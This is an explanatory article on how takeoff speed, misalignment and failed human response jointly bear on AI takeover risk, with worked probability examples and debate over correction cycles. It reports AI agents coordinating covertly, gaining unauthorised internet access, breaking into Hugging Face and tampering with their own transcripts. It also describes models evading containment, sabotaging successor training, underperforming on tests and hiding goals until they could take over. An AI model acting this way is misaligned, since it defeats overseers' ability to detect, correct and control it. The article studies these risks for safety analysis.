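# Causal dependence between takeoff speed, misalignment and failed human response

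## The fast takeover scenario and its three premises

The fast takeover scenario is a hypothesis about how people could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In this scenario, a developer builds an AI system about as capable as a human expert at most intellectual work, including AI research, and uses it to develop its successors. Each successor does the research better and faster than the last. Within months or less, the newest system is far more capable than any person or organisation, and it acts on goals that its developers did not intend. People either notice too late to switch it off or are unable to, and the system gains a degree of control over the world that nobody can take back.

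Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the first half of this scenario to I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The idea remained speculative for most of the next sixty years. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, judged on preliminary evidence that such an explosion is possible and listed loss of control over AI among its risks. Their co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton.

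The scenario needs three premises to hold together:

- Fast takeoff (F): AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it so quickly that progress which would have taken years at the earlier pace happens in months or less.
- Misalignment (M): the system that takes off pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject.
- Failed response (R): developers, governments and others do not detect, stop or reverse the dangerous system in time.

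Without a fast takeoff (F), people may still lose control, but over years and with chances to change course. Without misalignment (M), the danger comes from whoever commands the system. Without a failed human response (R), people contain the incident. Other writers divide the scenario differently (Joe Carlsmith's risk model has six premises), but with any such list, readers may be tempted to assign each premise a probability and multiply. That is correct only if the premises are independent, and there are several reasons to think they are not.

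### What takeoff speed measures

Writers have measured takeoff speed in ways that do not agree. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, went by clock time. As AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) summarises his scale, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom's reasoning about which to expect starts from an identity, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, sets out:

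rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom calls the point after which most of the effort comes from the system itself the crossover. From then on, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one, and growth accelerates unless recalcitrance rises to match. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. The guide's author doubts this argument and considers its most contestable step to be the claim that strong effort before the crossover will either produce explosive growth or bring the crossover close.

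Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed an economic test in 2018 under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even in a slow takeoff, output would grow by an average of about 19% a year over those four years. The test is a way to distinguish whether weaker AI transforms the world before the strongest AI arrives. AI Impacts looked for precedents for a fast takeoff in estimates of gross world product and found only two apparent cases in which output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. One was between 4000 and 3000 BC, and the other, for which records are sparse, was between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Critics object that output could stay on its old trend right up to a takeover, so the test's result would come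 too late to be useful.

Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI, measured takeoff speed differently, as the time from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his estimate as about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. The post compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Continuous progress can also satisfy F if it is fast enough, so F does not require a sudden jump.

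The definition of F given above follows Chan and colleagues, who define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A fast takeoff is such an acceleration in the stretch above human level. They concede in a note that a precise operational test has yet to be developed. Whether a takeoff counts as fast can depend on the measure used. Suppose that AI has already doubled world output over four years, and that a system then goes from human level to far beyond it in six months, making progress that would have taken five years at the earlier pace. This takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale, slow on Christiano's test, and fast on the definition used here.

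*Redefining Fast Takeoff* recommends measuring a takeoff by how much useful alignment work people can fit into it. By this measure, a transition of a few days might count as slow if tools had made researchers effective enough. The measure is a useful guide to danger, but it makes "fast" mean "with little room for alignment work", so a link between speed and misalignment would follow largely from the definition. If speed is measured by AI progress alone, evidence can test whether the two are linked.

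Takeoff speed is also separate from the date takeoff starts. A takeoff could begin in 2028 and last a decade, or begin in 2045 and last a few months. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* examines the case for preferring an early start and a gradual takeoff (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across the board). An early start leaves less time to prepare, while a fast takeoff leaves less time to react once it is under way. Start date and speed do interact, because some preparation cannot wait until takeoff is under way. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives reforming slow-moving institutions and agreeing to share power as examples of work that is feasible only if people do it before the explosion.

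### The present pace

F compares a takeoff with the pace of progress before it. The most common measure of that pace is the task horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the evaluation organisation METR, introduced the measure. The researchers timed human experts on a range of mostly technical tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of success against task length for each model to find where it crosses 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a task horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

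The pace has since picked up. Chan and colleagues estimate that horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024. At that rate they grow 16-fold in a year and 256-fold in two. This is rapid but not yet a fast takeoff, which would mean something like those two years of progress in three months, with horizons doubling about every eleven days.

METR's time-horizon measurements probably would not detect such a change. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged that set in January, 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer, which leaves few tasks for estimating the longest horizons. A takeoff could therefore begin among models whose horizons METR cannot yet measure reliably.

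### Misalignment, warning shots and the deadline for a response

M requires that the system that takes off be misaligned when it does so. A misaligned model that stays weak does not satisfy M, but M can still hold if an aligned model has a misaligned successor that takes off.

Developers cannot currently prove that a system has the goals they intended, and they rely heavily on fixing problems after they appear. Iterative alignment means finding and fixing alignment failures in one system before a much more capable one exists. Each correction cycle consists of noticing a failure, diagnosing it, changing the training and checking the result. The method depends on failures that people can see and survive. Such a failure is called a warning shot if it reveals a danger before the danger becomes uncontrollable. An incident in July 2026 is a plausible example. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents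 to work on cybersecurity evaluations, each supposedly in isolation. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work. People found out and could still stop the agents.

The words "in time" in the definition of R imply a deadline. The deadline is the point at which someone gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough to let their holder achieve complete domination of the world. A system could do catastrophic harm with much less, but after this point no human response can be expected to work. Takeoff speed affects how soon anyone reaches it. Ord points out that self-improvement widens the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a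 few months behind. If progress runs at ten times its old rate, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of progress at the old rate, and rivals or governments with older systems may have little means of resisting.

### Which premises might act on which

A diagram can show the possible dependences, with a node for each premise, another node for how visible the takeoff is to people, and arrows for causal influence.

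- F → M. A fast takeoff may leave too few correction cycles to fix the system's goals. Ord argues that larger jumps in capability from one release to the next would remove the chance to learn from the ill effects of systems of intermediate power.
- F → R. Laws, agencies and supply chains move at their own pace. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines: AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one recipient after another.
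- M → R. A misaligned system may work against the response, by evading containment or by sabotaging the training of its successors. An aligned system of the same ability would not, and might help.
- M → visibility of F. A system with something to hide may do deliberately badly on tests, so that people underestimate how far its abilities have come. This arrow leads to what people know about the takeoff and not to the takeoff itself, and from there a further arrow runs to R.

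Some factors outside these nodes may drive several premises at once. Automating AI research is the obvious example. Chan and colleagues expect it to speed up progress and also to weaken human oversight, because people who no longer do the research lose the opportunity and expertise to spot problems in it. Competition between companies or states may be another, since a developer in a race has reason to hurry, do less safety work and resist being slowed down.

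Not every arrow has to make matters worse, since the same automation could also speed up safety research. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* finds that slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall, but is not unambiguously safer. An arrow might also run from response back to speed, because a government can prevent F altogether by limiting how fast capabilities grow. It is cleaner to treat such limits as another outside factor and reserve R for the response to a dangerous system that already exists.

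An arrow from A to B means that A causes B, so changing A would change B. Two premises can also be correlated because they share a cause. Whatever the reason for the correlation, learning that one premise holds can be evidence for the other. A forecaster who wants only the joint probability of the scenario just needs to know how much more likely M is given F, but someone deciding what to do about the scenario needs to know why the premises are connected.

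Suppose this forecaster learns only that takeoff was fast. She should perhaps raise her estimate that the system is misaligned, for several possible reasons. First, engineers may have run out of time for repairs, in which case a pause in training would have lowered the risk. Second, the developer may have handed research over to AI systems and stopped checking their work, which caused both the speed and the misalignment. A pause without checking would then have achieved little, while human review would have helped even at the same pace. Third, the speed may be evidence about how machine intelligence works. If abilities can spread far beyond what a system was trained on but its intended goals do not, then fast progress and misalignment were both likely even before anyone built the system. This is also formally a common cause, but it is a fact of nature that people are uncertain about, and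 no policy can change it.

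## How dependence changes a joint probability

Whatever the reason that a fast takeoff and misalignment go together, the connection enters a forecast as a conditional probability. The probability of misalignment given a fast takeoff, written P(M|F), is P(F,M) divided by P(F). Multiplying both sides by P(F) gives P(F,M) = P(F) × P(M|F), and repeating the step for the third premise gives the chain rule:

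P(F,M,R) = P(F) × P(M|F) × P(R|F,M)

The chain rule holds for any three events, whether or not they affect one another. A forecaster can take the premises in another order, starting with P(R) and finishing with P(F|M,R), and must get the same answer, so the order of the factors does not show which premise causes which.

Two events are independent, in the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives, if the probability that both happen equals the product of their separate probabilities. Learning that one has happened then leaves the probability of the other unchanged, so P(M|F) = P(M). If P(R|F,M) = P(R) as well, the chain rule reduces to the simple product:

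P(F,M,R) = P(F) × P(M) × P(R)

The simple product can be wrong even when every pair of premises is independent. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and consider three events: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the coins land differently. Each event has probability 1/2 and any two are independent, so the simple product is 1/8, but all three can never happen together. Similarly, a forecaster could correctly find that every pair of premises is independent and still badly misjudge the probability of all three. The last factor has to be conditional on F and M together.

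The separate probability P(R) also needs interpretation, because it covers cases in which there is no dangerous system to respond to. A workable reading is that R holds in those cases if the response would have failed had such a system appeared. The chain rule avoids this problem because P(R|F,M) covers only cases with a fast takeoff and a misaligned system.

### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

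Suppose that a forecaster has estimated P(F), P(M) and P(R) but has no idea how the premises are related. She can still put limits on the joint probability. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, set out the Fréchet bounds, which for three premises are:

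max(0, P(F) + P(M) + P(R) − 2) ≤ P(F,M,R) ≤ min(P(F), P(M), P(R))

The upper bound holds because three events cannot all happen more often than the rarest of them. The lower bound comes from adding the probabilities that each premise fails. If each premise has probability 0.9, each fails with probability 0.1, so the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.3, and the probability that all three hold is at least 0.7. Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that the bounds for two events cannot be tightened without information about their dependence, and the same is true for three.

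Dependence can change the joint probability by a larger factor when the premises are unlikely. If each of the three premises has a probability of 0.9, the joint probability must lie between 0.7 and 0.9, so the simple product, 0.729, cannot be far wrong. If each has a probability of 0.1, the bounds are 0 and 0.1 and the simple product is 0.001, so the true figure could be a hundred times larger. Someone who thinks each premise very likely can therefore largely ignore dependence, but someone who thinks the scenario improbable because it needs several unlikely things to happen at once is relying heavily on independence.

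Even rough knowledge of the dependence narrows the range of possible joint probabilities. Ferson and colleagues point out that an analyst may know only that the dependence is positive, for example because two components share a manufacturer and a repair history. The lower bound then rises to the product of the individual probabilities. For three premises, the same bound holds if P(M|F) is at least P(M) and P(R|F,M) is at least P(R).

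Many analysts skip the bounds and multiply the probabilities, which assumes independence. Ferson and colleagues put this assumption first in a list of myths common among risk analysts, and they object in particular to assuming independence merely because evidence about dependence is lacking. They also say that analysts cannot safely ignore small correlations. In one of their examples, two events have probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22. Under independence, both happen with probability 0.064, but a correlation of just 0.2 raises this to 0.101, an increase of almost 60%. Under another definition of correlation they describe, a correlation of 0.2 raises the joint probability to only about 0.07. A conditional probability has no such ambiguity, which is a good reason to state dependence in that form.

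### Worked example 1: linked premises

Let P(F) = 0.3, P(M) = 0.4 and P(R) = 0.5. These numbers, like all those in the examples that follow, illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the real risk.

If the premises are independent, the joint probability is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06. The Fréchet bounds are 0.3, reached if every fast takeoff comes with a misaligned system and a failed response, and 0, reached if the three never coincide.

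Now suppose that misalignment is more likely in a fast takeoff, with P(M|F) = 0.6, and that a response to a fast, misaligned system usually fails, with P(R|F,M) = 0.8. The joint probability becomes 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144, which is 2.4 times the figure under independence.

It would be easy to conclude that dependence has more than doubled the risk of losing control to a misaligned system. However, that risk is P(M,R), which also includes takeovers after a slow takeoff (counting every takeoff that is not fast as slow). The forecaster began with P(M) = 0.4, and this is an average over the fast and slow cases:

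P(M) = P(F) × P(M|F) + P(not F) × P(M|not F)

Fast takeoffs contribute 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to the total P(M) of 0.4. Slow takeoffs must contribute the other 0.22, which makes P(M|not F) about 0.31. So if misalignment is more likely than average in a fast takeoff, it has to be less likely than average in a slow one. Suppose also that the response to a misaligned system fails 40% of the time when takeoff is slow (P(R|M, not F) = 0.4). Slow takeoffs then add 0.22 × 0.4 = 0.088 to the risk, bringing the total to 0.232, compared with 0.20 under independence.

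| Assumption | Risk in fast branch | Risk in slow branch | Total P(M,R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All premises independent | 0.060 | 0.140 | 0.200 |
| F and M dependent, R independent of both | 0.090 | 0.110 | 0.200 |
| F and M dependent, R dependent on both | 0.144 | 0.088 | 0.232 |

In this example, dependence mostly moves risk from the slow branch to the fast one. The fast branch gains 0.084 and the slow branch loses 0.052, so total risk rises by 0.032. If F and M are dependent but R is independent of both, total risk does not change. With P(M) and P(R) fixed, it can rise only if a failed response becomes more likely given misalignment. Here, P(R|M) rises from 0.5 to 0.58.

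The dependences raise the fast branch's share of the total risk from 30% under independence to 62%. This matters for deciding how to prepare, because plans that rely on learning from mistakes during takeoff then cover less of the risk, and work that people can finish before takeoff covers more.

All of this assumes that the separate probabilities were averages over fast and slow takeoffs. But the forecaster may have arrived at 0.4 and 0.5 by picturing a gradual takeoff. In that case her numbers were already P(M|not F) and P(R|M, not F), and the slow branch keeps its original risk of 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14. Adding the fast branch gives a total of 0.284, and P(M) rises to 0.46. The same conditional probabilities for the fast branch can therefore raise total risk by a little or a lot, depending on whether her first estimates averaged over both kinds of takeoff or assumed a gradual one.

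### Estimates that are already conditional

The chain rule already accounts for dependence. If a forecaster puts the probability of a fast takeoff, P(F), at 0.3, the probability of misalignment given a fast takeoff at 0.6, and the probability of a failed response given both at 0.8, the joint probability is 0.144. If a critic then notices that the premises are correlated and multiplies the result by 2.4 to adjust for it, the correlation is counted twice. The answer becomes 0.346, which is impossible because it exceeds P(F). With smaller probabilities, the same double counting might produce a plausible number, and the error could go unnoticed.

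Multiplying the probabilities is valid when a risk model states each premise conditional on the earlier ones, as some published models of AI risk do. But the estimates may still not be conditional, because a forecaster can easily write "given a fast takeoff" and then think about a typical case. One check is to ask the forecaster for P(R|M, not F) as well as P(R|F,M). If the two answers are the same, either she believes that speed makes no difference to the response or she has ignored the condition.

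Leaving out part of the condition also causes errors. In worked example 1, P(R|M) is 0.58 because it averages over fast and slow takeoffs. A forecaster who used P(R|M) in place of P(R|F,M) would get 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.58, or about 0.104, and understate the joint probability by more than a quarter.

Combining estimates from different people is even riskier. Suppose the estimates in one survey are P(F) = 0.3 and P(M) = 0.1, and the estimate in another is P(M|F) = 0.6. These figures contradict each other, since fast takeoffs alone would contribute 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to P(M).

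### Negative dependence

*Risk Assessment*, an engineering textbook, calls the dependence between two components positive if the failure of one makes the other more likely to fail, and negative if it makes the other less likely to fail. Ferson and colleagues illustrate negative dependence with two redundant safety systems, one of which always activates first in response to a certain kind of event. If use wears a system out and one system is used more, the other stays in better condition, and the probability that both fail is lower than the product of their individual failure probabilities.

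Negative dependence lowers a joint probability through the same chain rule. With the separate probabilities from worked example 1, but with P(M|F) at 0.3 and P(R|F,M) at 0.4, the joint probability is 0.036, compared with 0.06 under independence. An analyst who knew only that neither conditional probability exceeded its corresponding separate probability could place the joint probability between 0 and 0.06.

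The dependences among three premises can also have opposite signs. With P(M|F) = 0.6 and P(R|F,M) = 0.3, the joint probability is 0.054, which is close to the simple product even though neither conditional probability is close to the corresponding separate one. A strong positive dependence between two of the premises therefore does not show that the simple product is too low. An estimate near the simple product may also be fragile, because it can rest on two large effects that cancel. If an intervention removed only the second effect, returning P(R|F,M) to 0.5, the joint probability would rise to 0.09.

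### Worked example 2: a common cause

Premises can be strongly dependent even if none of them affects another. Suppose a forecaster is unsure whether she lives in World A, where something makes all three premises likely, or World B, where all three are unlikely. Within each world, the premises are independent.

| | Probability of world | P(F) | P(M) | P(R) | P(F,M,R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.576 |
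| World B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.006 |
| Weighted average | | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.177 |

The joint probability is about 0.177, and nearly 98% of it comes from World A. Multiplying the three averages gives 0.31 × 0.38 × 0.48, or about 0.057, less than a third of the correct figure. This product is too low because averaging first loses the information that the same world makes all three premises likely. Someone unsure which of two theories of AI development is right can avoid this error by working out the joint probability under each theory and then averaging the results.

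If the forecaster knew which world she was in, she would learn nothing more about misalignment from the takeoff speed. Philosophers say that the world then "screens off" one premise from the other, a term the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Hans Reichenbach. But she does not know which world she is in, and a fast takeoff is evidence for World A. Seeing one should raise her probability for World A from 0.3 to 0.77, and with it her probability of misalignment from 0.38 to 0.66. If she then learns that the system is misaligned, her probability that the response fails should rise from 0.76 to 0.86. The chain rule, with factors of 0.31, 0.66 and 0.86, gives 0.177 again.

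These factors are close to the 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 of worked example 1, which didn't specify the causes. Nobody could tell from the factors alone whether takeoff speed causes misalignment or something else causes both.

### Observing a slow takeoff and forcing one

Anyone who might change the speed of takeoff has to know whether speed causes misalignment or is only a sign of it. The standard illustration of this difference is a barometer, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes from Richard Jeffrey. A fall in air pressure regularly causes both a drop in the barometer's mercury and, soon afterwards, a storm. A low reading is good evidence that a storm is coming, but forcing the mercury down by hand would not bring a storm.

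The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation for this difference. P(M|F) is the probability of misalignment when people observe a fast takeoff, and P(M|do(F)) is the probability when someone makes takeoff fast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that intervening on a variable means setting its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other causal relation unchanged. On a causal diagram, this means deleting the arrows that point into the variable, so any change can spread only to the variable's effects.

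*Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) gives the corresponding arithmetic. First write the joint probability as a product in which each variable is conditional on its direct causes. In worked example 2 this is

P(world) × P(F|world) × P(M|world) × P(R|world)

Forcing a slow takeoff removes the factor P(F|world) and sets F to false, but keeps the other factors. P(world) is unchanged, so World A still has a probability of 0.3 and P(M) is still 0.38.

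Observing a slow takeoff is different, because all the factors remain in the calculation and the observation is evidence about which world we are in. A slow takeoff has probability 0.2 in World A and 0.9 in World B, so the probability of World A after seeing one is (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 0.09. P(M) falls to 0.25.

| | P(World A) | P(M) | P(M,R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about speed | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.258 |
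| People observe a slow takeoff | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.117 |
| People force a slow takeoff | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.258 |
| People bring about World B | 0 | 0.20 | 0.060 |

In this example, a government that slowed takeoff would leave the total risk of a misaligned takeover at 0.258. The slowdown would make the fast takeover scenario impossible by definition, since F would be false, but that scenario's 0.177 would become the risk of a takeover after a slow takeoff. An adviser who knows that misaligned takeovers are much rarer when takeoff is slow might mistakenly promise that the slowdown would reduce the total risk to 0.117.

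The mistake could continue after the policy was in place. People might take the slow takeoff as a sign that they were in World B. But they would have imposed the slow takeoff themselves, so it would not be evidence about which world they were in.

If speed is a cause of misalignment and of failed response, a slowdown reduces the risk. Suppose the dependences in worked example 1 exist only because speed affects the other two premises. Forcing a slow takeoff then lowers P(M) from 0.4 to 0.31 and total risk from 0.232 to 0.126, the same figures a forecaster would reach after observing a slow takeoff. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) attributes errors in predicting an intervention's effect to common causes that the decision-maker has not observed or allowed for. Whenever these exist, the effect of setting a variable differs from what observation suggests.

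Observing one variable can change the probability of another much more than forcing it would. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof for an extreme case in which two variables each take their value from a hidden common cause. Observing that one of them holds makes the other certain, but forcing it to hold leaves the other's probability unchanged.

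Takeoff may well involve both a common cause and some direct effects. In a modified version of worked example 2, a slow takeoff helps the response but has no effect on misalignment. P(R) stays at 0.9 in World A and 0.3 in World B when takeoff is fast, but falls to 0.6 and 0.2 when it is slow. Total risk is now 0.231. Observing a slow takeoff lowers it to 0.078, and forcing one lowers it to 0.172. Forcing a slow takeoff therefore still helps, but it reduces risk by well under half as much as the correlation would suggest.

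Changing the common cause can reduce risk far more than changing takeoff speed. In the original version of worked example 2, bringing about World B cuts total risk from 0.258 to 0.06. People can do this if the two worlds differ because of a choice they can reverse, such as leaving AI-run research unchecked, but if the difference is a fact about how machine intelligence works, they can at best find out which world they are in and prepare for it.

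Real policies also rarely change only one variable, as an intervention on a causal diagram does. A rule requiring outside reviewers to approve each stage of training affects both the pace of training and the quality of oversight. Its benefits could be larger than those of slowing takeoff by other means, such as limiting the supply of chips, even if both policies slowed AI down by the same amount.

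### Common-cause failure in engineering

Reliability engineers have long had to quantify this kind of dependence. They install backup equipment so that one breakdown does not disable a whole system, but a fire, a flood or a shared manufacturing fault can disable the backups too, which they call common-cause failure. Ferson and colleagues, citing a 1981 handbook on fault trees, report that such failures often outweigh random hardware failures.

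The simplest way to allow for common-cause failures is the beta-factor model. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, the model separates individual failures from common-cause failures and assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group. The parameter β is the fraction of a component's failure probability that comes from the common cause. Suppose two pumps each fail to start with probability 0.01. If their failures were independent, both would fail with probability 0.0001. If β is 0.1, the common cause disables both with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, ten times as high. (The model leaves out the chance that both fail separately, about 0.00008 here.) Adding a third pump would cut the risk to one in a million under independence, but in the beta-factor model the risk stays at 0.001 because the common cause disables all three.

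A failed response (R) has a similar structure, since several safeguards have to fail before a dangerous system escapes control. Developers, outside evaluators and governments might each catch such a system. But if they all rely on the same tests, a system that defeats those tests gets past all three, and another evaluator using the same tests adds little protection.

The beta-factor model has limits that carry over to AI. It covers only positive dependence, and β measures the fraction of failures that are shared without identifying their cause. Two plants could have the same β, one because of flooding and the other because of careless maintenance, but a flood wall would help only the first.

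Engineers can estimate such parameters from experience. The international safety standard IEC 61508 suggests a method that uses the beta-factor model, according to *Risk Assessment*. For American nuclear plants, Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* describes how analysts search failure reports for common-cause events and calculate parameters for related models. The 2020 update uses the most recent 15 years of data. Forecasters have no record of past AI takeoffs from which to calculate P(M|F) or P(R|F,M), so they have to estimate these from arguments about mechanism and from the behaviour of weaker systems.

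## Whether a faster takeoff leaves less time to correct alignment

The argument that a fast takeoff (F) causes misalignment (M) by leaving too few correction cycles has four premises:

1. Alignment improves mainly through correction cycles.
2. A cycle takes calendar time.
3. What developers learn from failures in one system still applies to the next, more capable one.
4. A fast takeoff fits fewer cycles between one level of capability and the next.

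Some developers' plans depend on such cycles. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a strategy for early AGI that prioritizes catching a misaligned model and changing course, since the first attempt at alignment may well fail.

### Counting the cycles

Suppose that the dangerous stretch, from the first systems that might do serious harm to systems that nobody could stop, would last 24 months at the present pace, and that a correction cycle takes 3 months. Developers then get 8 cycles. At ten times the pace the stretch lasts 2.4 months, or 0.8 of a cycle, so it ends before they have checked their first repair. If AI also makes the cycles five times faster, each takes about 18 days and 4 of them fit. These numbers are illustrative, but the formula behind them is general:

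number of cycles = (T / c) × (k / s)

Here T is the length of the stretch at the present pace, c is the present length of a cycle, s is the factor by which capability progress speeds up, and k is the factor by which correction speeds up. Takeoff speed affects the number of cycles only through the ratio k/s. If s and k are both 10, developers still get 8 cycles.

The ratio also determines how different the next system is by the time a repair reaches it. Chan and colleagues estimate that task horizons now double about every three months, or once in a three-month cycle. At ten times that pace, they would double ten times per cycle, and developers would be applying lessons from one system to another with a horizon about a thousand times as long. If cycles also ran five times faster, horizons would double twice per cycle, growing by a factor of four.

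A commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a 2026 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes the problem in similar terms, as a system that drifts off course faster than its controller can correct it. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, and Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.)

In an extreme case there might be no cycles. *Foom and Doom 1* guesses that once a future type of AI does anything that looks like early AGI, superintelligence will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. Thirty person-years is a month's work for 360 people. The essay contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, which expects the gap to take millions of person-years.

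### Which parts of a cycle AI can shorten

Faster thinking speeds up only the parts of a cycle that consist of thinking. *The Problem*, an essay for MIRI (Bensinger, Howe and colleagues, 2025), argues that a civilisation that thought 10,000 times faster than ours would not necessarily develop technology 10,000 times faster. Similarly, it says, a car that was 100 times faster would not let anyone shop for groceries 100 times faster, because there would still be traffic and time spent in the store.

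Suppose a 90-day correction cycle has 50 days of diagnosing the failure and designing a repair, 20 days of training and 20 days of watching the result. If AI does the diagnosis and design a hundred times faster, the cycle still takes 40.5 days, so correction is only 2.2 times faster. A takeoff at ten times the present pace then leaves time for 1.8 cycles. To get the fivefold speed-up assumed earlier, the steps AI cannot shorten would have to take at most 18 days.

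Long training runs may hinder the correction of alignment less than it seems, because they also slow capabilities. Progress cannot speed up very much if every new generation of AI takes months to train. If developers learn to train a new generation in days, they can probably retrain a faulty one just as quickly.

Observation is harder to speed up, though heavy use exposes some faults sooner. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in 2025, so a fault that shows up in one conversation in a million would occur many times a day. But if a fault develops only after a system has worked on its own for months, running more copies will not make it appear sooner. The commenter on *Irretrievability* cites the Mars Observer spacecraft, in which vapour built up over 11 months while no sensor registered a problem. Watching ten such spacecraft for a month each might not have revealed the build-up.

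Human judgement also takes time, because someone has to decide whether the evidence for a repair is good enough. People could delegate that decision to an AI, but then they would need grounds for trusting that AI.

Faster thinkers might also manage with fewer tests. Bensinger and colleagues contrast software developers at Google, who try several designs a day, with designers of space probes, who plan carefully and rely on cheap simulations because real tests are slow and expensive. Every test is slow to a very fast mind, so it could work like the probe designers on every project. But engineers can trust a simulation only when they understand what they are simulating, and nobody yet understands well enough how an AI's goals change as it becomes more capable. Until someone does, AI can probably save more time designing repairs than checking them.

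### Whether lessons from weaker systems still apply

Developers have had mixed success correcting failures in existing chatbots. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), recalls the Bing chatbot persona "Sydney", which flew into a jealous rage after failing to break up a journalist's marriage. Developers have since learned to prevent such open hostility fairly well, and it is now very rare. But in late 2022 companies trained their models, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users found that asking in Portuguese helped them get around this training. Developers had fixed the failure only in the conditions where they had looked for it. Commenters on *Contra Collier on IABIED* quote this second case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares that Collier was reviewing. Neither case is much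 of a guide to systems that deliberately hide their goals.

An alignment researcher in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* thinks that even such systems would show signs of bad goals before they could take over. People already use models for real work and will trust them with tasks lasting days and then months. To show no sign in that time, a model would have to hide its goals perfectly while still failing at other things. He expects increasingly large failures before any takeover, and thinks that if people lose control anyway, it will be because they "had many shots and missed them all".

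One objection, raised in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, is that an AI too weak to take over may have nothing to hide. It may not think about taking over, because such thoughts would not help it get what it wants. The first dangerous system might then be the first to scheme seriously. The essay says it is hard to judge whether that system will closely resemble its predecessors.

The researcher's argument also relies on having time between stages. His example is cybersecurity, where AI might match a top expert, then a top team, then a leading state. He takes METR's task horizons to quadruple every year, which suggests sizeable gaps between these stages. If each stage needs a horizon four times as long as the one before, the stages come a year apart at his rate, six months apart if horizons double every three months, and about three weeks apart if they double every eleven days, as they might in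 a fast takeoff. Developers might well notice a failure within three weeks, but they would struggle to repair it and check the repair before the next stage arrived.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky thinks one step can't be tested, however many cycles there are. He calls it the "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe. The online supplement to his book with Soares divides AI development into a period Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist being aligned, and a period After, when it could kill everyone if it preferred to. Alignment has to hold After, when people can no longer test it safely.

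The supplement compares this to making a colleague called Bob the mock dictator of a town to test whether he would be a safe dictator of the country. Bob may behave well in the town only because the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job.

Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) defines the first critical try as the first point at which AI has a decisive strategic advantage. From then on, people depend on what the AI chooses to do, because they can no longer count on its being too weak to overpower them. They may not know when they have reached this point, so they cannot plan a last round of corrections just before it.

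Carlsmith accepts that such a point may well come but denies that this alone is alarming. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to deadly poison, because the drinker could not learn from a mistake, but the water is almost certainly fine. The moon landing succeeded on the first try because engineers had learned enough under similar but safer conditions. The worry about AI therefore also depends on the claim that people cannot learn *enough* about a powerful system's motives from weaker systems.

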